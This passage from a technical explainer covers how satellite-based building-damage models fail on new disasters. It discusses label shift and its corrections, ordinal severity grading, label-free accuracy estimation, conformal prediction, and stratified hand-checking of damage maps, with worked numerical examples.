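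Ground data have their own flaws. Voelker and colleagues describe the ministry's survey, which gave a damage class to about 1.3 million buildings in 11 provinces. The ministry revised its published classes several times in the month after the earthquakes, presumably in part because residents objected. It also put very few buildings in the "moderately damaged" class, arguably because of the rules its inspectors followed, so Voelker and colleagues left that class out of their analysis. They found that the satellite-based maps of the earthquakes disagreed with one another and concluded that much more ground data would be needed to establish how accurate each method is.

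Smaller comparisons had more favourable results. Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues describe an earlier study that checked a model's output against 830 ground assessments, with damage reduced to two classes. The model's average precision, which summarises precision over all possible thresholds, was 0.81 or 0.86, depending on how the researchers converted the ground grades. They matched each ground record to any building within 20 m, so some records may belong to a neighbouring building. After the 2020 Beirut explosion, another study found a correlation between a radar damage map and inspections of 172 buildings.

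Images can also make damage look worse than it is. After Hurricane Laura struck Lake Charles, Louisiana, in 2020, officials used drone images instead of ground inspections. According to a 2024 National Academies study cited by Manzini, Tripathi and colleagues, people misjudged the damage in those images, and repairable houses were demolished.

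## A different share of damaged buildings

A model can fail on a new disaster even when the hazard, region and sensor are familiar, because the share of damaged buildings differs from the share in its training data. Fewer than 0.2% of buildings were damaged in Mandalay, while about 80% of the buildings in one set of images of Hurricane Matthew are labelled as damaged.

Suppose a model flags 85% of damaged buildings and wrongly flags 5% of undamaged ones. If the share of damaged buildings changes in a new event but each class looks as it did in training, both rates stay the same. This change is called label shift, and the table shows how it affects a map of 10,000 buildings.

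| | 30% damaged | 2% damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged buildings | 3,000 | 200 |
| Damaged and flagged | 2,550 | 170 |
| Undamaged but flagged | 350 | 490 |
| All flagged | 2,900 | 660 |
| Precision | 0.88 | 0.26 |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The model distinguishes damaged from undamaged buildings as well as before, with the same AUC. But a team that visits every house it flags in the second event will find no damage at nearly three out of four. Overall accuracy rises from 92% to 95% because the model classifies undamaged buildings more accurately than damaged ones, and a larger share of buildings are undamaged this time.

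When damage is very common, the model's flags are mostly right, but many of the buildings it leaves unflagged are damaged. If 80% of the buildings are damaged, precision is 0.99, but the model misses 1,200 damaged buildings and correctly leaves 1,900 sound ones unflagged, so 39% of the unflagged buildings are damaged.

Researchers in medical imaging have measured the same effect. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) trained networks for 30 diagnostic and similar tasks, then changed only the class proportions in the test images, up to a ratio of ten to one. F1 moved by as much as 0.46 from its value on the balanced development images, and thresholds tuned on those images were no longer the best.

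### Correcting the count and the scores

If recall and the false-alarm rate are known, simple algebra recovers the true number of damaged buildings. The flagged share is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms:

flagged share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

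In the second event the model flags 6.6% of the buildings, so the true share is (0.066 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* describes the same correction, which epidemiologists use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The corrected total is useful for estimating shelter needs or costs, but it doesn't show which of the 660 flagged buildings are damaged.

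For individual buildings, the correction applies to the scores. A score of 0.60 means odds of 0.60/0.40, or 1.5 to 1, that the building is damaged. Those odds depend partly on how common damage was in training, and Bayes' theorem replaces the old share with the new one:

new odds = old odds × (new class odds / old class odds)

The odds that a building was damaged were 0.30/0.70 in the training data and are 0.02/0.98 now, so each building's odds must be multiplied by 1/21. For a building with a score of 0.60, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.071, and the score falls to about 0.07. A building is now more likely damaged than not only if its original score is above 0.95.

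Buildings below this level may still be worth visiting. If missing a collapsed house is 20 times as bad as a wasted visit, a visit is worthwhile whenever the odds of collapse are above 1 to 20, and 0.071 is above that. Once the probability has been corrected, the threshold should depend on how bad each kind of error is. Godau and colleagues recommend scoring models by expected cost for the same reason.

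A satellite example shows what happens without this second step. Latinne, Saerens and Decaestecker (2001) classified the land cover in a satellite image into 11 types. They trained their model on equal numbers of pixels from each type, but the real shares ranged from 0.1% to 29.7%. Correcting the scores with estimated shares cut the overall error from 33.6% to 27.8%, but the error on roads, which covered 0.7% of the image, rose from 32% to 76%. Using the true shares instead raised it to 85%, so bad estimates weren't the cause. Minimising the total number of mistakes means accepting more mistakes on rare classes, such as damaged buildings after many disasters.

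### Estimating the new share without labels

Nobody knows the new share on the first day, so a service has to estimate it from the model's outputs on the unlabelled images. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, do this with expectation maximization, which repeats two steps:

1. Correct every score as if the current guess at the share were true, starting with the share in the training data.
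2. Average the corrected scores, and use the average as the next guess.

Suppose the model gives only two scores, 0.88 to flagged buildings and 0.06 to the rest, and both are accurate when 30% of buildings are damaged. On the event with 2% damage, the successive estimates of the damaged share are 30%, 11.7%, 6.5%, 4.6% and 3.7%, and they keep falling towards 2%.

In practice, estimates of the true share are imprecise. In one of Saerens and colleagues' simulations, the training share was 50% and the true share was 10%. Expectation maximization gave an estimate of 14.7%, and a version of the count correction gave 18.1%, both too close to the training share. Using the first estimate still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, compared with 94.0% with the true share.

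The count correction also works for more than two classes. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call their version black-box shift estimation, because it needs only the model's final labels. It starts from a table of how often the model gives each label to each true class. Take the invented three-class model from the scoring example near the start, and suppose that on a new event it labels 19% of the buildings intact, 36% damaged and 45% destroyed. The true shares must satisfy

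0.19 = 0.90 × intact + 0.33 × damaged

0.36 = 0.10 × intact + 0.67 × damaged + 0.25 × destroyed

0.45 = 0.75 × destroyed

The last line gives 60% destroyed, and the other two then give 30% damaged and 10% intact. The uncorrected map showed 45% destroyed.

The equations have a single solution only if the model labels the classes differently. If it gives minor and major damage the same mixture of labels, no calculation can recover how much of each there is. If it barely separates them, the equations can be solved, but *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) cautions that the calculation can magnify small errors in the table. With two classes, for example, a recall of 0.15 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05 give a denominator of 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes an error of ten points in the estimate.

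Expectation maximization is often more precise than black-box estimation because it uses the model's scores rather than only its predicted labels. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, found that its mean squared error could be two to ten times lower in tests on synthetic data and standard image collections. The advantage depends on calibrated scores, which neural networks seldom produce without further adjustment. Garg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which expectation maximization did worse than black-box estimation when it used a network's raw scores.

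Neither method helps much with small areas, even though the share of damaged buildings can differ as much between two neighbourhoods as between two disasters. In the worked example, the estimate of 2% has a margin of error from chance alone of about 0.6 percentage points either way with 10,000 buildings. With 500 buildings, the margin is about 2.7 points, which is larger than the estimate itself. These margins assume that the model's errors on different buildings are independent. But a patch of shade or an unusual type of roof can cause many errors together, so the real margins are wider.

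### When the classes look different too

All of these corrections assume that recall and the false-alarm rate are the same on the new event as in training. Suppose that 2% of the 10,000 buildings are damaged but recall has dropped to 0.50. The model flags 100 damaged buildings and 490 undamaged ones, 5.9% of the total, and the count formula returns

(0.059 − 0.05) / (0.85 − 0.05) = 0.011

The estimate is 1.1% instead of 2%, and the error can't be detected from the output because an event with 1.1% damage and the old recall would produce the same number of flags. The corrected figures are nearly right for the flagged buildings, implying that 16% are damaged when the actual share is 17%. The large error is in the number of damaged buildings the model missed, which the figures put at 17 when it is 100.

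A change in the false-alarm rate is sometimes easier to notice. If the rate falls to 3% while recall stays at 0.85, the formula returns a negative share, which is impossible. But if the rate rises to 6%, the formula returns a plausible 3.2%.

A model's recall can drop even if each grade of damage looks the same as before. For example, a model might find 95% of destroyed buildings and 45% of partly damaged ones, with both grades counted as "damaged". If 80% of the damaged buildings in the training data were destroyed, overall recall was 0.85. In a new event where only 10% of the damaged buildings are destroyed, it drops to 0.50. Merging grades can therefore invalidate the correction.

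In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) ran a similar experiment on reviews with one to five stars. They changed the share of positive reviews by adding or removing positive reviews from only one category, which also changed the mix within the positive class. The corrections became less accurate and could make the estimates worse than leaving them uncorrected.

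In another of their tests, the methods learned from one category of reviews and were applied to another, while the true share of positive reviews stayed at 50%. Expectation maximization was wrong by an average of 20 percentage points in one direction of transfer and 11.5 in the other. Counting the positive labels without correction was wrong by 11 and 7. But when the share had halved and the mix of categories matched the training data, expectation maximization was wrong by 1.5 points and counting by 7.7. So correction helps when the share has changed a lot and the appearance of the classes only a little. González and colleagues see no general way to tell from unlabelled data which kind of shift has occurred.

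Knowing the true share of damaged buildings, perhaps from a ground survey, is not enough to determine how to correct the scores. Tasche (2025) points out in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers* that many different corrections produce scores with the right average. For example, the service could multiply every score by the same constant instead of changing the odds. The table compares these two corrections for the flagged buildings in the two-score example, when the service knows that 2% of all buildings are damaged.

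| | Actually damaged | Odds correction | Constant scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall still 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Recall down to 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The odds correction is exact under label shift but much too high when recall has dropped. Scaling comes close in the second case, but only because of the numbers in this example. The right correction depends on how the new event differs, which can't be determined from the share alone.

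Labels from the new event can be used to partly check whether only the share of damaged buildings has changed. Tasche notes that a pure label shift does not change AUC, so a change in AUC too large to be chance shows that something else has changed. An unchanged AUC is weaker evidence that nothing else has. Valentijn and colleagues found a high AUC and a low macro F1 on Joplin. Label shift would produce this pattern, but other changes could too.

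This kind of correction cannot repair a model that has lost the ability to rank buildings, because the two-class version never changes their order. *MASH-Bench* (2026) gives an example from an unrelated field, the classification of mass-shooting risk. On one data source, precision and recall for the highest risk class were both zero, and they remained zero after a correction that used the true class shares.

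### Damage profiles in the BRIGHT Challenge

The two unseen disasters in the BRIGHT Challenge had very different mixes of damage. The California wildfire destroyed 4,729 of 7,321 buildings (65%), while the Jamaica hurricane left 3,307 of 6,063 (55%) damaged but still standing. If a model's boundaries between damage classes were fitted to an average of past events, they would be badly placed for both.

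The ranking of the severity classes by score changed between familiar and unseen events. In the second-placed team's own validation, average precision was 0.409 for destroyed buildings, 0.354 for intact ones and 0.038 for damaged ones. On the unseen events, the leading teams scored highest on damaged buildings, at roughly 0.24 to 0.34, and about 0.1 on intact ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that no severity class is inherently easy or hard.

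Part of this reversal follows from how precision is calculated. In the worked example, precision rose from 0.26 to 0.88 only because damage became more common, and at least a quarter of the buildings in the challenge's final test were damaged but standing. However, a larger share of damaged buildings isn't enough to produce high scores. On the same images, the organisers' baseline scored 0.004 for damaged buildings, 0.003 for destroyed ones and 0.055 for intact ones. The leading teams had adapted their systems to damage, which apparently lowered their scores for intact buildings somewhat.

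The winning team sorted the training disasters by damage profile into those with mostly destruction, those with mostly partial damage and those with a balance of the two. A separate network then identified the type of scene in each new pair of images, and the system adjusted its thresholds for that type. For a wildfire, it lowered the threshold for "destroyed" and raised the one for "damaged", so a doubtful building was more likely to count as destroyed.

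This was the only ranked entry to exceed 0.1 mAP on the wildfire. The other leading teams did adequately only on the hurricane. The result is good evidence for adapting to the damage profile, but not for resetting thresholds in particular, because the team also trained on pseudo-labels and combined several models. The published comparisons don't isolate the effect of the thresholds.

Setting thresholds by type of disaster is also cruder than estimating the shares. It works if wildfires destroy most of the buildings in the images, as this one did, but it could fail for hurricanes. Partial damage dominates in the images of Hurricane Matthew, while most buildings in the images of Hurricane Michael are intact, so a threshold suited to one would be wrong for the other.

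Fixed thresholds are attractive because nobody has to adjust them during a response. *Neurosymbolic disaster assessment from satellite imagery* (2026) tested a system called SIREN on three disasters, using the same threshold for destroyed buildings each time. Its count was off by an average of 1.7 buildings per pair of images for the Palisades fire, 3.2 for Hurricane Ian and 8.0 for the Eaton fire. Two competing systems also did worst on Eaton, so its images may contain more destroyed buildings. Still, the error on one fire was a poor guide to the error on the other, even though both burned near Los Angeles in the same month.

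### Severity as an ordered scale

Most damage models treat damage grades as unrelated categories. For a rescue team, calling a destroyed house intact is a much worse mistake than calling it damaged, but the usual training objective therefore penalises both equally if the model gave the correct grade the same probability.

An ordinal model uses the fact that the grades have an order. In a common design, the network gives each building one severity value s, and two boundaries, b₁ and b₂, divide the scale into intact, damaged and destroyed. The probabilities are

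P(damaged or destroyed) = σ(s − b₁)

P(destroyed) = σ(s − b₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. With s = 1, b₁ = 0 and b₂ = 2, the probabilities are 0.27 for intact, 0.46 for damaged and 0.27 for destroyed. If a service lowers b₂ to 0.5 for a fire that left few buildings half-burnt, the probability of "destroyed" rises to 0.62 and that of "damaged" falls to 0.11. The probability of "intact" does not change. Adapting the model to a new damage profile then means setting two numbers, which is feasible with very few labels.

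Chen and colleagues recommend treating severity as ordered or explicitly calibrated, and considering the two boundaries separately. The second-placed team's experience supports this separation. One version of its model raised average precision for damaged buildings from 0.038 to 0.105 but lowered it for destroyed buildings from 0.409 to 0.302. Moving the boundary between these classes had mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. An ordinal model would make this trade-off easier to control, but it would still confuse buildings whose severity values overlap.

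*BDANet* (2021) mentions an earlier system that combined a neural network with ordinal regression to grade earthquake damage. The BRIGHT results give a reason to try ordinal grading, but they don't test it, because neither leading team appears to have used it.

The damage scale may be the larger obstacle. A single severity value makes sense if each higher grade means more of the same kind of damage. On xBD's scale, this is true of wind damage, where higher grades mean more of the roof is missing. Flood grades depend instead on the water or mud around the building. A boundary learned from missing roofs has no clear equivalent for floods, so an ordinal model would probably need different boundaries, and perhaps a different severity value, for each hazard.

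Boundaries also move when another organisation sets them. González and colleagues simulated this with their reviews by changing how many stars counted as positive, so a three-star review could be positive in training and negative in the test. The same change occurs if someone trains a damage model on xBD's grades and tests it against Copernicus's. The same building in the same image can then get different grades, and correcting for the share of damaged buildings would not reconcile the two definitions.

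## Noticing that the model is failing before ground reports arrive

On the first day of a response, a mapping service has images and a model's output but no reference labels, so it can't measure the model's accuracy. It can still check for signs that the model is failing. Some checks take only a few minutes of computing, and others require a map of the hazard, such as the extent of a flood. The most informative check takes hours because analysts have to look at buildings one by one.

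The cheapest signals come from the model and the unlabelled images:

| Signal | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | The model's probabilities | A number for each building | Confident mistakes |
| Distance from the training data | The network's internal features for old and new images | A number for each image | Familiar-looking images that now mean something else |
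| Disagreement | The outputs of two or more models | The buildings in dispute | Mistakes that the models share |
| Estimated accuracy | Confidence or agreement, on past events and on the new one | One figure for the event | Changes in how confidence or agreement relates to mistakes |

### The model's own confidence

A network gives each class a raw score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. For class j,

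p_j = e^(z_j) / Σ e^(z_k)

where the sum runs over all classes. The model's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Suppose one house gets raw scores of 4 for "intact" and 1 for "damaged", and another gets 1 and −2. The confidence is 0.95 for both, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores. But the second house has lower scores overall, which can mean that its image contains few of the features the network learned in training.

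Confidence therefore reflects how far a building is from the boundary between classes, and an unfamiliar image can fall far from it by chance. If fresh snow or harsh light doubled the strength of the first house's features, its scores would roughly double to 8 and 2. Its confidence would rise to 0.998, even though the image had become less like the training data.

The energy score, one of several detectors that *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) describes, keeps the information that softmax discards:

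E = −log Σ e^(z_k)

The two houses have energies of −4.05 and −1.05, and a higher energy suggests a less familiar image. Energy wouldn't help with the snow, because doubling the scores lowers it further.

Low confidence is still useful for finding buildings the model may have misgraded. *DamageArbiter* (2026), which grades damage in street-view photographs, separates a model's ambiguous mistakes, where two grades had similar probabilities, from its overconfident ones. An analyst who reviews the buildings graded with the least confidence will find many ambiguous mistakes but few overconfident ones.

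Leaving out doubtful cases can also make a model look better than it is. In *Monitoring Unplanned Construction Using Satellite Change Detection* (2026), accuracy rose from 0.83 to 0.94 when the researchers kept only the more confident half of the predictions. They caution that high accuracy doesn't show that the model finds most of the changed places. The confident half could be mostly places that clearly hadn't changed.

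### Distance from the training data

Just before its final layer, a network describes each image by a list of numbers, its features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far the features f(x) of a new image lie from those of the training images. If μ_c is the average feature list for class c, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around these averages, then

D(x) = min over c of √[(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)]

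The matrix Σ⁻¹ puts the features on a common scale. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10 in training, a difference of 10 is a distance of 10 in the first feature, which would be very unusual, but an ordinary distance of 1 in the second.

Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, tested such detectors on xBD. They trained a network on images of one disaster and measured how well each detector could distinguish those images from images of another disaster. Averaged over seven tests, six of them on xBD, the AUC was 0.88 for Mahalanobis distance, 0.91 for energy and 0.92 for plain confidence. So confidence tends to fall on a new disaster, though it can stay high for many images.

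The paper's own method, TARDIS, groups new images with training images by their features and treats groups with few training images as unfamiliar. It then trains a small classifier to tell familiar images from unfamiliar ones. The paper's summary reports an AUC of 0.98, but the seven separate results average 0.95, level with the best of the older methods.

All these detectors may be too sensitive to serve as a failure alarm. TARDIS distinguished images of one area in Portugal taken before a wildfire from those taken after it, with an AUC of 0.95. It also distinguished California's Woolsey fire from the Santa Rosa fire, with an AUC of 0.93. Yet in Dietrich and colleagues' tests on coarser images, a network trained on the Woolsey fire graded damage from the Santa Rosa fire well, so the alarm would have flagged a model that was working. Ekim and colleagues don't report the underlying model's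 accuracy, so their test shows that a detector can recognise a new disaster, which responders already know about, but not that it can recognise a failing model.

The same problem has appeared outside imagery. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks as the COVID-19 pandemic hit. Standard detectors flagged a shift in all eight, but the size of the shift had almost no relation to how badly each model failed (a correlation of at most 0.19).

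Distance is probably more useful for comparing places within one event. A district photographed through haze may stand out, and an analyst can look there first. Computing time is no obstacle, since Ekim and colleagues estimate that one graphics processor could screen 10 m images of mainland Africa in under four hours.

The detectors have a more serious weakness after earthquakes. An unbroken roof over collapsed floors has nearly the same features as a sound house, so the distance stays small. The detectors can also miss a change that affects only the share of damaged buildings, because each building still looks like others of its class.

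### Disagreement between models

A service can train the same network several times from different random starting points. Grades from the resulting ensemble tend to differ more where the training data left more doubt about the right answer. If three of five models grade a house as damaged and two as intact, an analyst should look at it.

Farajpoor and Narimani (2026) point out in *Geospatial foundation models and deep learning for climate resilience* that agreement between models doesn't establish that they are correct when they share inputs, labels or biases. For example, five networks trained on xBD may all have learned that an unbroken roof means an intact house, and all five will then miss a house that collapsed beneath an unbroken roof. Models of different kinds are less likely to share a mistake. *DamageArbiter* compares an image-only network with one that also uses language, but both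 can still be wrong if the photograph doesn't show the damage.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. If it is 0.90, about 90% of the grades should be right, but only if the confidence is calibrated on the new event. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which works in two steps:

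1. On labelled buildings from past events, find the threshold at which the share of buildings with lower confidence equals the model's error rate.
2. On the new event, take the share of buildings below that threshold as the estimated error rate.

For example, a model might misgrade 10% of past buildings and have a confidence below 0.72 on 10% of all past buildings. If its confidence is below 0.72 on 25% of the buildings in the new event, its estimated accuracy there is 75%.

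Garg and colleagues compared ATC with average confidence and with a method that uses the rate of disagreement between two models to estimate the error rate. The table shows the average gap between each method's estimate and the true accuracy, in percentage points, after recalibration on the original data.

| Test data | Average confidence | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, by land use | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
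| Photographs, familiar categories with new subtypes (four datasets) | 21.6–29.9 | 20.6–29.6 | 6.6–18.3 |

ATC was clearly the best, but a new disaster may resemble the second row more than the first. If a damage model has trained only on burnt houses, rubble is a new subtype of the familiar category "destroyed". An estimate that is off by 18 points could make a poor map look acceptable.

Both confidence methods also assume that a given appearance still means the same thing, as *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) notes. If intact roofs start to conceal collapsed floors, the model's confidence and estimated accuracy don't change.

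Accuracy is also the wrong figure to estimate when damage is rare. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) calibrates each class separately to estimate precision, recall and F1. This method cut estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks and by more than half on outlining tasks. The tests used ordinary photographs and medical scans, and mainly covered changes in how the images were taken.

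Small errors in very low probabilities can change an estimate of recall substantially. Suppose a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 buildings. If the flagged buildings have an average damage probability of 0.70 and the others 0.05, the expected numbers of damaged buildings are 700 and 450, so the estimated recall is 700/1,150, or 0.61. If the model is overconfident and gives the unflagged buildings an average of 0.01 instead, the estimate rises to 0.89, although it flags the same buildings.

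Agreement between models offers another route. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares many networks on familiar and new data. On many datasets, the points for agreement between pairs of networks lie along a straight line, and the points for accuracy lie along almost the same one. Agreement needs no labels, so it can supply the line. In a simplified example, pairs that agree on 90% of familiar images agree on 75% of new ones, and pairs that agree on 80% agree on 60%. The line is then

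new = 1.5 × familiar − 0.60

and a model with an accuracy of 0.86 on familiar data should have about 0.69 on the new data.

The paper doesn't claim that the pattern is universal. The method works only if models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, but in the BRIGHT Challenge, teams' rankings on familiar and unseen disasters were only weakly related. The challenge wasn't a direct test, because it scored mAP and some teams adapted their systems to the new images.

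Few studies have tested any of these signals on disaster images. Farajpoor and Narimani examined 137 hazard studies, 14 of them on damage. Of the 137, 16 used some method to express uncertainty and only two produced explicitly calibrated probabilities. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) finds that research on satellite images has received relatively little attention. Ekim and colleagues used relevant images but didn't measure damage accuracy, while the tests of ATC, class-by-class calibration and agreement measured accuracy on other kinds of images.

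### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction gives each building a set of possible grades that is guaranteed to contain the true grade with a chosen probability, such as 90%. A simple version needs labelled buildings that the model hasn't trained on, say 99 of them. Each gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true grade. The service sorts the scores from low to high and calls the 90th score q. For a new building, it lists every grade with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.8, a building with probabilities of 0.55 for intact, 0.35 for damaged and 0.10 for destroyed gets the set "intact or damaged".

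If the new building is drawn from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is why the guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated. It does require exchangeability, which means that the old and new buildings could swap places without changing the probabilities. On a new disaster, the model's errors are usually larger, so the scores exceed q, and the sets miss the true grade, more than 10% of the time.

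*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows, by resampling medical images, that a change in class proportions is enough to break the guarantee. The guaranteed 90% is an average over all buildings. Suppose 95% of past buildings were intact, and the prediction sets contained the true grade for 93% of intact buildings and 33% of damaged ones. In a disaster that damages 60% of the buildings, the average drops from 90% to 57%, even if every class looks the same as before. A service that knew the new proportions could reweight the old labels to match them.

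The loss is hard to foresee. In the supply-chain study, the share of sets containing the right answer fell by less than 1% on some tasks and by more than 70% on others, though all eight tasks covered the same period. The models had become more confident on the tasks that failed worst, so a user watching for low confidence would have had no warning.

Calibrating on several regions helps somewhat. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) did this for satellite images with 62 types of land use, and its prediction sets contained the correct type 88.6% of the time, against a target of 90%. Asia and Europe were harder than the other regions. The typical set contained about seven types. On a three-grade damage scale, wide sets would often include every grade. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026), sets calibrated on regions with plenty of data, such as Europe and the Americas,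 did worse in the least favourable region than sets calibrated where data were scarce. A service could similarly calibrate on many past disasters, but this would protect it only against a new mixture of those disasters, not against a disaster unlike any of them.

### Checks against outside facts

Independent information about the hazard shows where damage is likely. Shaking maps estimate how strongly the ground moved in an earthquake, wind swaths trace the path of a storm, and flood extents and fire perimeters mark the affected area. A service can overlay any of these on the damage map and compare the share of buildings flagged as damaged in each zone.

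Suppose a model flags 6% of buildings where the shaking was severe and 5% where it was too weak to damage anything. Most of the flags are then probably false alarms. Every flag in the area of weak shaking is false, so the 5% estimates the false-alarm rate without needing labels. The service can use this estimate to correct its count of damaged buildings, provided that the buildings and images in that area resemble those where the shaking was severe.

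There is no such shortcut for recall, because nobody knows how many buildings inside the zone are damaged. If a model flags few buildings where shaking was severe, the model may be failing or the buildings may be strong. Comparing the flags with the shaking is still worthwhile. The xBD-trained network that Gençoğlu and Ekenel tested on the Turkish earthquake did badly on destroyed buildings, but its F1 for undamaged ones was 0.97, so most of its map would have looked right. Comparing that map with the shaking might have exposed the failure.

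The comparison is more direct for floods because xBD's scale grades flood damage partly by the water around a building, so a house flagged as damaged far from any water is suspect. But the flood map can also be wrong. Farajpoor and Narimani note that the water visible when the satellite passes isn't necessarily the flood's greatest extent. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (2026) found a Copernicus flood map whose annotator had marked flooded forest in some places but not in others.

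These checks work for districts but rarely for single houses. A model that marks every house inside a fire perimeter as destroyed would match the perimeter perfectly but misclassify every house that survived. Models that classify a building by its surroundings will also tend to pass these checks, even when they are wrong about individual buildings.

Reports from residents can supply some of the missing detail. *CrisiSense-RAG* (2026) combined social media posts and calls to a city helpline with images of Hurricane Harvey, and recorded where the text and the images gave conflicting estimates. It recommends manual review in those places and wherever there are few reports. A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, since people in the worst-hit streets may have no power or signal.

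### Checking a sample by hand

Analysts get their first direct measurement of the map's errors by checking a sample of buildings by eye. Suppose again that a model flags 1,000 of 10,000 buildings. Analysts randomly draw 100 flagged buildings and 100 unflagged ones.

| | Buildings | Checked | Found damaged | Estimated total damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100 | 70 | 700 |
| Unflagged | 9,000 | 100 | 5 | 450 |

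Estimated precision is 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.60 to 0.78. Estimated recall is 700/(700 + 450), or 0.61, but this figure is much less certain. Finding five damaged buildings out of 100 is consistent with a true share of about 2% to 11%. Across 9,000 buildings, that means 180 to 990 missed, so recall could be as high as 0.80 or as low as 0.41, even if the figure of 700 is exact. Overall accuracy would vary less, from 95% with 180 missed to 87% with 990 missed.

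Measuring recall takes many checks because missed damage is usually rare and spread through a large group of unflagged buildings. The analysts checked 100 of these buildings and found five damaged, so each of the five represents 90 missed buildings across the map. If they had found none, up to about 3% of the unflagged buildings, or about 270, could still have been damaged. Checking 400 unflagged buildings and finding 20 damaged would narrow the range for recall to about 0.5 to 0.7.

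Missed damage is also the error a service most needs to know about. Teams that visit flagged houses will discover the false alarms themselves, but nobody may visit the unflagged houses for days. *HASTE* cites an independent study of a model that its developers used after the 2023 Turkish earthquakes. The model rarely flagged undamaged health facilities (high specificity), but it missed many damaged ones (low recall).

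Stratified sampling gets more out of the same effort. The analysts divide the unflagged buildings into groups by how likely they are to be damaged, then sample at random within each group. Suppose 1,000 of them scored just below the threshold or stand where the hazard was worst, and 35% of these are damaged, compared with 1.25% of the other 8,000. The total is still 450. The best division of the checks is in proportion to

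N × √(p × (1 − p))

where N is the size of a group and p is its share of damaged buildings. Here that means 35 checks in the small group and 65 in the large one. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error, falls from about 196 missed buildings to 137. Without the groups, the analysts would need about 206 checks for an equally firm estimate.

The analysts have to guess p in advance from the model's scores and the hazard map. A bad guess wastes effort but doesn't bias the result, because they choose at random within each group and weight each group's result by its true size. This makes the method safe to use with a model that may be failing. The analysts should also spread the checks across the area, since neighbouring houses often share the same shadow, roof type and damage.

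*HASTE* builds a hand check into its software. An analyst labels a validation sample, and the program reports precision and recall, along with an estimate of the total number of damaged buildings and its 95% interval. The interval includes a correction for the share of buildings already checked, which reduces the standard error by

√((N − n) / (N − 1))

With 100 checks among 9,000 buildings the reduction is under 1%, but in a village of 300 it is 18%.

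The analysts' mistakes matter most in the unflagged group. If they wrongly call 2% of sound buildings damaged, about two of the five buildings counted as missed are probably sound, and the true recall is about 0.72 instead of 0.61. A second analyst could recheck those five buildings in minutes.

Analysts who check the model against the same image can't catch damage that the image doesn't show. HASTE's analysts work this way, so if a building has collapsed under an unbroken roof and both they and the model label it intact, the model's label counts as correct. In Antakya, people examining satellite images found about 73% of the damage that ground inspectors recorded. If that ratio applied here, the 1,150 visibly damaged buildings would imply a true total of about 1,575, and recall would be about 0.44. Cioppa and colleagues suggest a separate class, "potentially damaged", for buildings with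 debris or a destroyed building beside them, which would mark where inspectors should look for damage the image can't confirm.

### Whether accuracy on a new disaster is predictable

Cioppa and colleagues argue that it is impossible to predict a model's performance on a new dataset, and conclude that good results in a competition can't guarantee accuracy in the next disaster. They recommend that an independent body keep some test data permanently secret so developers can't tune their models to it.

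They offer no proof, and the evidence they cite is weaker than their claim. Some of it comes from *A Methodology to Evaluate Strategies Predicting Rankings on Unseen Domains* (Piérard, Deliège and colleagues, 2025), a study of 40 methods for separating moving objects from the background in 53 videos. A ranking from one video put a random pair of methods in the right order on another video about 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the worst cases, the order on one video tended to reverse on another. Piérard and colleagues call prediction "far from being an easy or solved problem", but they don't call it impossible. They also found that using only videos of the same category, such as bad weather, usually improved the worst-case results. In damage mapping, the BRIGHT team that held out whole events got a usable forecast of its final score.

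Garg and colleagues prove a stronger claim. Even a service that knows the full distribution of the old images and labels, P(x, y), and of the new images, P(x), can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy on the new data only if these distributions, together with assumptions about the shift, determine the new P(y|x), the probability of each damage label given an image.

Two earthquakes could produce identical images even if every unbroken roof covers a sound house in the first and a fifth of them cover collapsed floors in the second. The model would give the same grades in both, with the same confidence. Distance from the training data, disagreement and ATC would also be the same, since they depend only on the images and the old data. But the model's accuracy would differ, so no estimate of accuracy calculated from these inputs could be right in both cases. Each label-free method works when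 its assumption about the shift is true, and the images alone can't fully confirm that assumption.

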